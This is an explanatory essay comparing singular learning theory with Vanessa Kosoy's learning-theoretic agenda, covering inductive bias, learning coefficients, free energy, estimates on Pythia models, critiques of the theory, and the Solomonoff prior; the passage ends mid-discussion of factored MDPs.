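# How the Aims of Singular Learning Theory and Infra-Bayesian Agent Theory Compare

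## Two research programmes and the words they share

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. It describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers pursue both to advance AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

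Both groups say they study inductive bias and generalization, but these terms are loose enough to cover quite different work. From outside, the two programmes can look as if they address the same problem. For example, *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes open questions from both in a section headed "Generalisation and Inductive Bias". It takes a little learning theory to see how the work differs.

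### Fitting a curve to five points

Suppose a learner sees five points, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and has to predict the height y at other values of x. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of curves it can choose from, here all polynomials of degree five or less. Six coefficients determine each curve, and these are the model's *parameters*. A large neural network has billions of parameters. The *loss* measures how badly a curve fits the data, for instance by the average squared gap between the predicted and observed heights.

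The straight line y = x has a loss of zero. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4),

whatever the number c, because the added term vanishes at all five points. At x = 5 the line gives 5, while the curve with c = 1 gives 125. The data do not favour either. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit, and here it settles the whole prediction. Neural networks are in the same position on a larger scale. UK AISI traces their biases to a long list of design choices, among them the optimiser, the architecture and the order in which the training data arrive.

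A bias can arise without anyone choosing it. Training by *gradient descent* starts from some setting of the parameters and repeatedly makes the small change that reduces the loss fastest. (Neural networks use a stochastic version, in which each step uses a random batch of the data.) If gradient descent starts with all six coefficients at zero, it ends up at c ≈ −0.0055 and predicts about 4.35 at x = 5. Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, because of where the procedure starts and how it moves.

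A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any data come in. The learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The result is the *posterior*. If the only candidates are the line, with prior weight 0.9, and the c = 1 curve, with 0.1, the posterior weights are still 0.9 and 0.1 because both predict the five points perfectly. A sixth point at (5, 5) would rule out the curve.

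*Generalization* is how the learner performs on cases outside its training data. The term covers both new values of x from the same range as the old ones, between 0 and 4, and values from outside that range. A learner can do fairly well on its training distribution and be very wrong just beyond it. For example, the c = 1 curve is about 1.4 away from the line at x = 2.5 but 120 away at x = 5.

The true curve may lie outside the hypothesis class. Suppose it is y = x + sin(πx), a wave around the line that also passes through all five points but is not a polynomial. Learning theorists call a problem *realizable* when the truth is among the learner's hypotheses and *nonrealizable* when it is not, as in this case. More data will not lead a Bayesian learner to give the true curve any weight, because its prior gave it none.

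*Regret* applies to learners that act, and measures how much less reward a learner gets than the best policy would. Suppose values of x arrive one at a time, and for each one the learner predicts a height and loses the squared error from its reward. If the truth is the line, the best policy loses nothing, and a learner that answers with the c = 1 curve at x = 2.5 has a regret of about 2 for that round. A *regret bound* is a theorem that limits an algorithm's total regret in every environment of a stated class. Agents in the full sense face a harder problem than this curve-fitter, because their actions also change the situations they face later.

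### Watanabe, Murfet and Timaeus

In the polynomial model, any change in the coefficients changes the curve. Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, explained in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024) that much of classical statistics depends on this property. The standard theorems assume that different parameters give different probability distributions and that even an infinitesimal change of parameter alters the distribution. When both conditions hold, the posterior concentrates in a bell shape around the best parameter as data accumulate.

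Neural networks break both conditions, and so does the very small model y = a·b·x, where the slope of the line is the product of two parameters. Setting a = 1, b = 1 gives the same line as a = 2, b = ½. No amount of data can separate these two settings, whereas a sixth point would remove the freedom in c. Statisticians call such models *singular*. Watanabe and his collaborators worked out over some twenty years how Bayesian learning proceeds in them. In their theory, the posterior can jump from one region of parameter space to another as data come in, moving to a solution that is more complex but fits better. The theory measures that complexity by a number called the learning coefficient.

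Murfet, an algebraic geometer, came to singular learning theory through deep learning. He had watched AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and read an early paper on how networks improve with scale, and he went looking for mathematics that might explain them. When he first opened Watanabe's book, he thought its central claim could not be true and put it away. He came to alignment later. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask how singular learning theory could contribute to it, and Murfet at first answered that it was no use. He told Filan that Kosoy's work was among the parts of the alignment literature he understood at once, but that it seemed "quite far from statistical learning theory", the general study of when and how fast a learner can learn from data.

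That remark is the closest thing to a direct comparison from Murfet's side, but it deserves little weight because he was recalling a first impression of only the parts he then understood. The impression is also surprising, because Kosoy takes most of her tools from learning theory.

By the middle of 2023 Murfet had changed his mind. He now thought that networks might acquire their internal structure in stages, somewhat as embryos do, and that Watanabe's mathematics could help to find the stages. This approach became known as developmental interpretability. That October, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) launched Timaeus, a nonprofit built around the approach, in *Announcing Timaeus*. It started with a $142,000 grant and hoped that singular learning theory would improve the fundamental understanding of large learning machines. In a later review of its work, Timaeus described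 its aim more narrowly as understanding how training data give rise to a model's behaviour. Murfet gave up a tenured post to direct its research.

In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus's researchers were joining members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new nonprofit, Sequent, now called Resolution. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its areas of interest include singular learning theory and agent foundations. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents, and is the area where Kosoy works.

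### Kosoy, Appel and CORAL

Kosoy first described her agenda in 2018. Its fullest later statement, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), gives the goal as a "general mathematical theory of intelligent agents". An agent in this sense builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans. Kosoy concentrates on agents because she expects the worst dangers to come from AI systems that plan towards the wrong goals, and the remedy to involve systems that plan towards the right ones.

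Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI is a Bayesian learner whose prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on shorter programs, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Kosoy organises the foundational part of her agenda around AIXI's defects. One is the amount of computation it requires. Another is that AIXI does well on average over its prior, which doesn't guarantee that it does well in the world it actually inhabits, so she wants regret bounds or similar guarantees. A third is that a realistic agent can only use hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, and the world is more complicated than any of them, just as a sine wave doesn't match any polynomial exactly.

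Infra-Bayesianism is one answer to this last difficulty. Its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions, which leave part of the world undescribed. In the curve example, a hypothesis might be only that the height always lies within 1 of x. The wave fits this hypothesis even though no polynomial matches the wave. The agent judges each option by the worst case the hypothesis allows, so it would predict a height of x, which guarantees a squared error of at most 1 under that hypothesis.

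*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the programme is "often conflated with infra-Bayesianism", and that without the wider context it is not even clear why infra-Bayesianism matters for alignment. The programme also includes work on languages for describing the world efficiently, on agents that reason about their own computations, and on the theory of deep learning. Most of the overlap with singular learning theory lies in these other parts of Kosoy's agenda. Infra-Bayesianism itself concerns how to decide under partial knowledge, while singular learning theory concerns the geometry of network parameters, so a comparison of only those two would mostly show differences.

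She pursues it with Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor, in a tiny group called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, or CORAL. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, put the group's spending over the previous year at about $400,000. Kosoy is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel and director of AI research at ALTER, an organisation that has offered a prize for work on the agenda. The group's results are mostly theorems. For example, Kosoy lists a 2025 paper, with Appel as first author, that proves regret bounds for models which attach a convex set of probability distributions to each decision.

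### The same phrases on both sides

Researchers in both programmes use some of the same terms. Kosoy's appeal lists three focus areas for CORAL, including compositional learning theory, which would explain how learners exploit the way the world's regularities are built out of parts. She hopes that it may account for the generalization properties and "inductive biases of deep learning". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a Timaeus paper that Murfet co-wrote, is aimed at understanding the "inductive biases of deep RL algorithms". In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from rewards. The paper is about agents and measures them by regret. A reader who had seen only these two passages could fairly conclude that the groups had converged.

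Kosoy also writes that if compositional learning theory does not explain deep learning, it may instead lead to alternative algorithms that compete with deep learning and have strong theoretical guarantees. Either outcome would suit CORAL, but Elliott and colleagues need the explanation, because they ask what principles determine the agents that deep reinforcement learning produces. A new algorithm that worked nothing like a neural network could be a success for Kosoy without helping to answer their question.

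UK AISI's agenda shows a similar split. It lists both programmes under one heading but with a separate question for each, and researchers could answer either one without answering the other. For singular learning theory, the question is whether learning coefficients, measured during training, can predict when a model's abilities or honesty will change abruptly. For Kosoy's programme, it is whether anyone can devise a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and still lets an agent plan efficiently.

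The two programmes are still linked. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers, the networks behind today's language models, already learn according to the kind of prior that Kosoy is looking for. If so, working out a transformer's inductive bias would also reveal something about that prior.

### Goals, criteria of success and the order of problems

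The thesis that the shared words hide different aims combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. All three are inferences from the groups' writings, and neither Murfet nor Kosoy has argued for them as a set.

The programmes may differ in their goals. On this view, researchers in singular learning theory want to explain the systems that training already produces, while Kosoy wants a general theory of agents, which could support designs that do not yet exist. The statements of purpose from Timaeus and CORAL fit this view well. The overlap between the programmes counts against it, since Kosoy also hopes to explain deep learning, and Elliott and colleagues have extended Watanabe's theory to agents.

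Elliott and colleagues and Kosoy also differ in what they would accept as success. Elliott and colleagues study an idealized learning process, derive predictions from it and check them against real training runs. The idealization is justified if the predictions come true. Kosoy wants to prove that a given design is aligned within a mathematical model, or at least to reach conjectures as well supported as those that cryptographers rely on, and then to check that the model's assumptions hold in practice. The difference is more one of emphasis than of principle, since Elliott and colleagues prove theorems too, and Kosoy calls theory and experiment together "extremely powerful". Resolution seeks asymptotic guarantees of safety for training methods, though it says it does not aim to prove them for neural networks.

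The claim about order has the most direct support, because Kosoy states her own ranking. She considers deep learning theory relevant but does not prioritise it, partly because academics already give it plenty of attention, and she mentions singular learning theory as an interesting approach within it. Timaeus began with deep learning theory. But this claim is the weakest evidence about aims, because two people can agree on which problems need solving and still start with different ones. If order were the only difference, the programmes would be dividing the work on a common problem.

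## Inductive bias as a measurable property of a trained network

Singular learning theory measures inductive bias in a trained network with one number, the learning coefficient λ. This coefficient describes how freely the parameters can move around a solution before the network gets noticeably worse. Among solutions that fit equally well, a Bayesian learner with enough data gives more posterior weight to those that allow more movement, so λ describes which of them the learner favors. Watanabe proved this for Bayesian learners in the limit of unlimited data. Engineers train networks by gradient descent on finite data, and most of the doubts about the theory come from that difference.

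### Regular and singular models

Neural networks are singular because they break the two conditions on which classical statistics depends. A model that meets both is *regular*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) states the second condition, that every small change of parameter alters the distribution, in terms of the *Fisher information matrix*. This matrix measures how fast the model's distribution changes as the parameters change. In a regular model it is positive definite everywhere, so a small step in any direction changes the distribution by an amount that grows with the square of the step.

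The loss of a regular model is shaped like a bowl near the best parameter setting. In the singular model y = a·b·x, with a true slope of 1, the loss forms a long valley along the curve a·b = 1. In a neural network, the best settings can form surfaces of many dimensions that cross each other, and the number of parameters is then a poor measure of how complex a solution is.

### How fast the good parameters run out

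If a model has one parameter w and its *excess loss* (its loss above the minimum) is w², the settings with an excess loss of at most ε form the interval from −√ε to √ε, which has length 2ε^(1/2). If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of ε in this length, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

With ε = 0.0001, the w² interval is 0.02 long and the w⁴ interval is 0.2 long. If ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the w² interval shrinks by a factor of 100, but the w⁴ interval, which surrounds the flatter minimum, shrinks by a factor of only 10. The flatter minimum is simpler because it takes fewer digits to write down a parameter that is good enough. Lau and colleagues express this in bits: λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

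With many parameters, volume replaces length. Near a solution, the volume of settings with an excess loss below ε behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε shrinks. Here c is a constant and m, the *multiplicity*, is a whole number that is often 1. When the volume covers only the neighbourhood of one solution, λ is that solution's *local* learning coefficient. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, describe λ direction by direction. A direction in which the loss rises as a square contributes 1/2, one in which it rises as a fourth power contributes 1/4, and an unused direction contributes nothing.

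The geometry depends on the data as well as on the model. The slope model has two parameters, but λ is only 1/2 when the true slope is 1, because one direction is free. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, works through the case where the true slope is 0. The excess loss is then proportional to a²b², which vanishes on both axes. The good region has an area of order ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε), so λ is still 1/2 but m rises to 2, and there is slightly more room around the point where the axes cross than elsewhere along them.

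λ differs from the more familiar idea of flatness as low curvature. An excess loss of 100w² gives an interval a tenth as long as w² does, but the exponent is the same. Lau and colleagues also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Curvature does not, so a researcher could make a minimum look flatter just by writing the same model in different units.

### The free energy formula

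The *evidence* for a region of parameter space is the probability the model gives to the whole dataset, averaged over the region's parameters with the prior as weights. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the evidence. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F), so a region whose free energy is 10 lower than another's is about 22,000 times as probable.

For n data points, Watanabe's formula is

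F = nL + λ log n + lower-order terms.

L is the average loss at the best setting in the region, where the loss on a data point is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The term nL penalizes poor fit and grows with every data point. The term λ log n penalizes complexity. With n data points, the posterior barely distinguishes settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n. These settings occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n. The lower-order terms include −(m−1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows, which contains the effect of the prior.

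Suppose that a network can solve a task in two ways. Solution A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10. Solution B fits as well as possible, with an excess loss of 0, but has λ = 50. Leaving out the lower-order terms and the part of the loss that both share, and using natural logarithms, the free energies are:

| Data points n | A: 0.01n + 10 log n | B: 50 log n | Solution with more posterior weight |
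|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 345 | A |
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 | A |
| 42,600 | 533 | 533 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, at about n = 42,600. The odds change abruptly, from more than 8,000 to 1 in favour of A a thousand data points before the crossing to more than 8,000 to 1 in favour of B a thousand points after it. The omitted terms and chance variation in the sample would both shift the crossing. A constant difference of 10 in the omitted terms, for example, would move it by about 1,100 data points.

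In this example, the bias ranks solutions differently depending on the amount of data. The learner favors a cruder solution while data are scarce and switches when that solution's accumulated error outweighs its lower complexity. A developer who tested the system at 30,000 data points would be studying A and would learn little about how the system behaves at 60,000.

The bias also changes with the amount of data when two solutions fit equally well. For the Bayesian learner with five points and two candidate curves, the prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1 stayed the same while both curves fitted. But if A and B had the same loss, the odds in favour of A would grow roughly as n^40, because B's region of good settings shrinks faster as the amount of data grows. *Patterning* (2026), which is about choosing training data to produce a desired internal structure, relies on this effect. The preference for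 A comes from how the architecture maps parameters to behaviour, so nobody has to put it into the prior.

Watanabe's theory also gives λ/n as the leading term in a Bayesian learner's expected error on new cases from the training distribution. Researchers dispute how much this explains about real networks.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can directly compute the volume around a solution in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from the average rise in loss when they use a particular random procedure to perturb the trained parameters.

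The one-parameter cases show why this works. If the excess loss is w² and values of w are drawn with probability proportional to e^(−t·w²), the average of t·w² is exactly 1/2 for any t. If the excess loss is w⁴ and the probability is proportional to e^(−t·w⁴), the average of t·w⁴ is exactly 1/4. In both cases, t times the average excess loss equals λ.

For a network with trained parameters w*, the estimate is

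λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at w*).

The product nβ takes the place of t. β is an *inverse temperature*, which sets how strongly the loss keeps the samples near the bottom of the valley. The recommended value, from Watanabe's theory, is β = 1/log n. Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters slightly downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. The pull keeps the samples near the solution of interest.

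The estimator was tested on deep linear networks, whose only operation is matrix multiplication. These networks behave simply but have complicated parameter geometry, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has derived exact values of λ for them. The estimates matched these values in networks with up to 100 million parameters.

Nobody knows the true λ of most networks, so researchers usually compare estimates made under the same conditions. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different optimiser settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower λ estimates and higher test accuracy. Training loss could not have shown this difference, because it fell to zero in most of the runs. This experiment comes closest to a direct measurement of inductive bias, because the λ estimates differed with the kind of solution each setting produced, even though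 the networks fitted the training data about equally well.

The sampler, SGLD, is the weak part of the method. Elliott and colleagues, who extend the theory to reinforcement learning, note that neural networks typically violate the assumptions behind SGLD's convergence theorems. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning before it was numerically stable.

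### From toy models to language models

An early test used the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version that is trained to compress six input features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each stored feature becomes an arrow in the plane, and the tips of the arrows tend to form the corners of a regular polygon.

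Chen and colleagues derived λ exactly for several of these. The pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687, while the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The hexagon's sixth arrow fixes three more parameters (two coordinates and a bias term), which adds 3/2 to λ. The free energy formula therefore predicts that the posterior will move from simpler, less accurate polygons to more complex, more accurate ones as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues confirmed the main predicted transition experimentally.

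They then trained the same model by stochastic gradient descent. The loss fell in sudden steps, and the estimated λ jumped up at each one, a pattern they called "opposing staircases". They proposed that a transition in the Bayesian posterior underlies each jump in training. The resemblance is suggestive, but the Bayesian transitions happen as the dataset grows, whereas the jumps in gradient descent happen as training goes on, and the number of training steps does not appear in the free energy formula.

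In a hackathon project, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob studied networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. A network can learn this task by memorising the sums in its training data or by finding an algorithm that works for all sums. Vaintrob, who later became singular learning theory's most detailed critic, reports that the λ estimate tracked the description length of whichever algorithm the network had learned.

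Larger experiments followed on Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether λ predicts how far a model can be compressed. They used quantization, which rounds each parameter to a point on a grid. If many nearby parameter settings have similarly low loss, a coarse grid should do little damage. For models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. The number of grid intervals required rose linearly with estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98).

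This is the strongest evidence so far that the estimates mean something in language models, since the researchers measured compressibility without using the sampler. But there are reasons to discount the R² somewhat. The fits cover only selected ranges of checkpoints, and each line follows one model through its training, during which both λ and the required number of intervals rise. Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted the number of intervals against the training step instead, so some other quantity that grows steadily in training might have fit nearly as well. Results for other kinds of compression were weaker. For example, with factorisation of the weight matrices, the relationship levelled off late in the training of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

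The absolute values of the estimates are also hard to believe. They are in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of parameters, and they change with the inverse temperature. The recommended inverse temperature, 1/log n, was too unstable to use. Urdshals and colleagues therefore keep the settings fixed and compare only checkpoints of the same model.

Other researchers have used the same sampling to measure *susceptibilities*, which describe how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them to separate known groups of attention heads in a 3-million-parameter transformer, and named the quality of the sampling as their main limitation. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. Half of these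 matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool.

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues published a more demanding test on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They tested whether the parts of the network that matter most for closing nested brackets correctly are also the parts whose parameters have the least room to move. They divided the model into 144 components and used interventions, such as switching a component off, to identify 26 that carry out the task. They compared these results with the local geometry of every component at 154 checkpoints only after identifying these 26.

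At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the components much as the interventions did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. Across training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the typical effect across the whole model, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all the components share.

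A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component. Changes in this count correlated with changes in causal effect at 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence by growing stronger along directions that are already constrained, which raises the curvature without adding to the count. If they are right, λ is better suited to detecting that a mechanism has formed than to following its growth.

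Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler, under its usual settings, moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions. Such samples no longer describe the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When they made the pull towards w* strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

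The free energy formula describes a learner that weighs every parameter setting at once, whereas gradient descent follows one path and may never come near the region where most of the posterior lies. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

The polynomial learner with five points is a small example of this gap. The points constrain five of the six directions in coefficient space, and the loss grows quadratically along each of the five, so λ = 5/2 at every perfect fit. Because λ is the same at all of these fits, it cannot explain why gradient descent starting from zero always ends at the one with c ≈ −0.0055.

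The measurements do not require training to be Bayesian. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which researchers treat the neighbourhood of the point that training reached as its own small Bayesian model. A solution has a local learning coefficient, λ, however the network reached it. This justifies measuring λ, but it does not explain why training arrived at one solution and not another.

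Other replies try to show that noisy gradient descent has a similar bias. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with random noise in continuous time, starting from parameters with zero loss. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero on both axes. It rises as the square of the distance from the line y = 0, so λ = 1/2 there, and as the fourth power of the distance from the line x = 0, where λ = 1/4. When the downhill pull is strong, the mathematics suggests that a process starting on y = 0 will wander along that line until it reaches the crossing, then stay on x = 0. More generally, Larsson finds that the process moves towards solutions with lower λ, and that the pull towards them grows without limit close to them.

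This mechanism could lead training to favour the same solutions as a Bayesian learner without any Bayesian calculation. But Larsson assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not true of real stochastic gradient descent, and that the loss function is smooth in a way that excludes many common networks. The analysis concerns the loss on a fixed sample, whereas Watanabe's formula uses the geometry of the loss over the whole data distribution. Larsson also identifies a candidate for the limiting behaviour but does not prove that the process converges to it.

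Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material. Measurements show that weights drift more slowly late in training than they would under ordinary random motion, which partly supports the model. In the model, training settles locally into a modified Bayesian posterior that gives extra probability to regions stochastic gradient descent can easily reach. The derivation assumes large batches and parameters that are already near a flat point of the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also treats stochastic gradient descent as sampling from a posterior, at a temperature that rises with the learning rate, but it assumes small batches and noise that varies little from place to place.

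None of these arguments rules out a training path that gets stuck. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that if the zero-noise limit is taken before the limit of infinite training time, a network can stay in a local minimum forever, even though the posterior has almost no weight there. The replies make a shared bias plausible for noisy training near a good solution, but they are much less informative about the early stage, when a network may settle into one region rather than another.

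### Finite data and very large networks

Vaintrob's objection, in the undated essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, would apply even if training were perfectly Bayesian. Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's formula is correct for a fixed network once the number of data points, n, is large enough, but objects to how large n must be. The theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the data grow without limit, but real networks have enormous numbers of parameters. In the worst case, the data needed to guarantee the formula grow exponentially with some power of that number.

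The formula also requires the singularity to be exact. For the loss w⁴ + 0.001w², the square term dominates very close to zero, so the true λ is 1/2. But the fourth-power term dominates until the loss falls to around one millionth. A learner with n data points can only distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n or more, so with far fewer than a million data points it behaves as if λ were 1/4. Almost any small disturbance of a singular loss function makes it regular, so a loss function can look singular at every scale that matters in practice and still have the λ of a regular one.

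The first of Vaintrob's two examples is a version of modular addition. *Mean-field theory*, a method from physics, describes a large network by the statistical distribution of its neurons. It predicts the Bayesian result for this task, and experiments agree. Each neuron's input weights are approximately a random draw from one fixed distribution, so each neuron contributes a fixed amount to the free energy. No single singularity determines that amount, which is an integral over the distribution, whereas Watanabe's λ is always a rational number.

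The other example is writing a weight matrix as the product of two matrices. Singular learning theory gives a useful answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks, Vaintrob says, the i-th largest value is often close to i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the hundredth value is about 0.16 and the thousandth is about 0.06, with no gap separating the small values from the large ones. According to Vaintrob, treating the small values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. The essay doesn't include the full calculation, so this conclusion deserves less weight than the modular-addition case.

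Lau and colleagues succeeded with deep linear networks, but this does not settle the matter, because they tested cases where the exact λ is known from theory. Ji and colleagues' results support Vaintrob on the main point. If a component had a definite number of constrained directions, the count would level off as the measurement became finer. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the count kept growing because the curvatures ran from large to small without a gap. Within the region where the model's predictions stayed the same, a quadratic approximation accounted for almost all of the loss.

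Supporters of the theory have a partial answer. Urdshals and colleagues cite Zhongtian Chen and Murfet's theorem that the temperature acts as a "resolution dial" on the loss landscape. On this view, an estimate describes how much room a solution has at a chosen resolution. Urdshals and colleagues hypothesize that comparisons between checkpoints are fair as long as the resolution stays the same. This view would explain why λ estimates predict compressibility, since rounding the parameters also tests the room around a solution at a finite scale. But accepting it means giving up the claim that the measured number is Watanabe's λ.

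If the objection holds, researchers can still measure the bias of a trained network, but they cannot rely on Watanabe's theorem to predict it. Vaintrob would accept that outcome, and praises much of Timaeus's experimental work while proposing to describe it in terms from physics, as measurements of free energy and heat capacity, which make sense with or without singularities. Vaintrob also hopes that singularities may still matter in some smaller set of variables than the weights.

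## Inductive bias as something to be designed

Researchers in singular learning theory measure the inductive bias of a network that has already been trained. Kosoy instead asks what bias an agent should have, states the answer as a list of requirements, and looks for a prior that meets them.

### The Solomonoff prior

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets its bias from the Solomonoff prior, a formal version of Occam's razor that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Fix a programming language in which every program is a string of bits. A program that describes an environment gets a weight of

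2^(−length in bits),

so each extra bit halves the weight. If a 100-bit program and a 120-bit program have predicted everything so far equally well, the shorter one has 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of the longer one. These odds stay fixed for as long as both programs predict perfectly, unlike the odds between two equally accurate network solutions with different λ. In the example with five points, this prior would favour the line y = x, because a program for the c = 1 curve has to spell out the extra term.

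The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because adding a translator lets a program written in one language run in another. The translator may be long, so the choice of language still matters to an agent with little data.

This prior is why no computer can run AIXI. To update the prior, the agent has to know what each program predicts, but some programs run forever without giving an answer. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify these programs.

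The obvious fix is to limit the running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, for example, gives less weight to slower programs. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, such limits typically make the agent computable, but running it still takes far too much computation. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is too many to try one by one.

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the search. A *pseudorandom generator* is a short, fast program that stretches a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from coin flips. An agent with a time-limited Solomonoff prior would tell them apart, because the generator and its seed together make a short program. After a few thousand bits, this program would have most of the posterior weight, and the agent could predict the rest of the sequence. An efficient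 algorithm that did this would break the generator. If secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can do the updating that this prior requires.

Kosoy suspects that time limits work badly because they are unrelated to how a language builds large programs out of small ones, so she is looking for a different language.

### Four requirements

The prior that Kosoy wants is a *frugal universal prior*, or more exactly a family of such priors. It has to meet four requirements:

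- It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
- For each hypothesis, a computer can feasibly find a nearly optimal *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing actions. "Feasibly" could mean in time polynomial in the length of the agent's history and of the hypothesis's description, so that the time grows like some fixed power of these lengths and not exponentially.
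- If the world contains no irreversible mistakes, a feasible learning algorithm has a good regret bound.

Kosoy thinks the learning requirement is probably stricter than the planning requirement. An agent can hardly learn to act well in a world if it could not find a good policy even when told exactly how that world works.

The Solomonoff prior satisfies the demands for simplicity and richness but fails the other two. The priors that researchers can already compute with have the opposite problem, since most of them cover only small *Markov decision processes* (MDPs). An MDP is the standard model of a world that responds to actions. At each step the world is in one of a set of states, and the agent picks an action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning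 with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) notes that this requires considering how actions change later states as well as the immediate reward.

If there are few states, all of this fits in a table. With 10 states and 4 actions, the table has 40 rows. An agent that can keep moving between the states will eventually fill in every row, and can then compute the best policy.

But such tables usually don't allow the learner to apply Occam's razor. In a corridor of 100 cells where the action "right" always moves the agent one cell along, a person would guess the rule after a few steps, but a learner that treats every row of the table separately has to test the cells one by one. Small tables are also too simple to describe anything like the real world, and the algorithms work only if the agent can always get back to where it was. Kosoy finds the same shortcomings in the somewhat more powerful models that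 researchers can handle, such as MDPs with linear features.

### Languages for worlds made of parts

A larger table would not solve the problem, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects in the world. Suppose an agent runs a factory with 12 machines. Each machine has 10 possible levels of wear, and at every step the agent decides whether to run or service each machine. The machines do not affect one another, and the total reward is the sum of their individual rewards.

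As a single MDP, the factory has 10^12 states. Each state allows 2^12 = 4,096 combinations of actions, so the table has about 4 × 10^15 rows. At one step per second, visiting every state just once would take more than 31,000 years.

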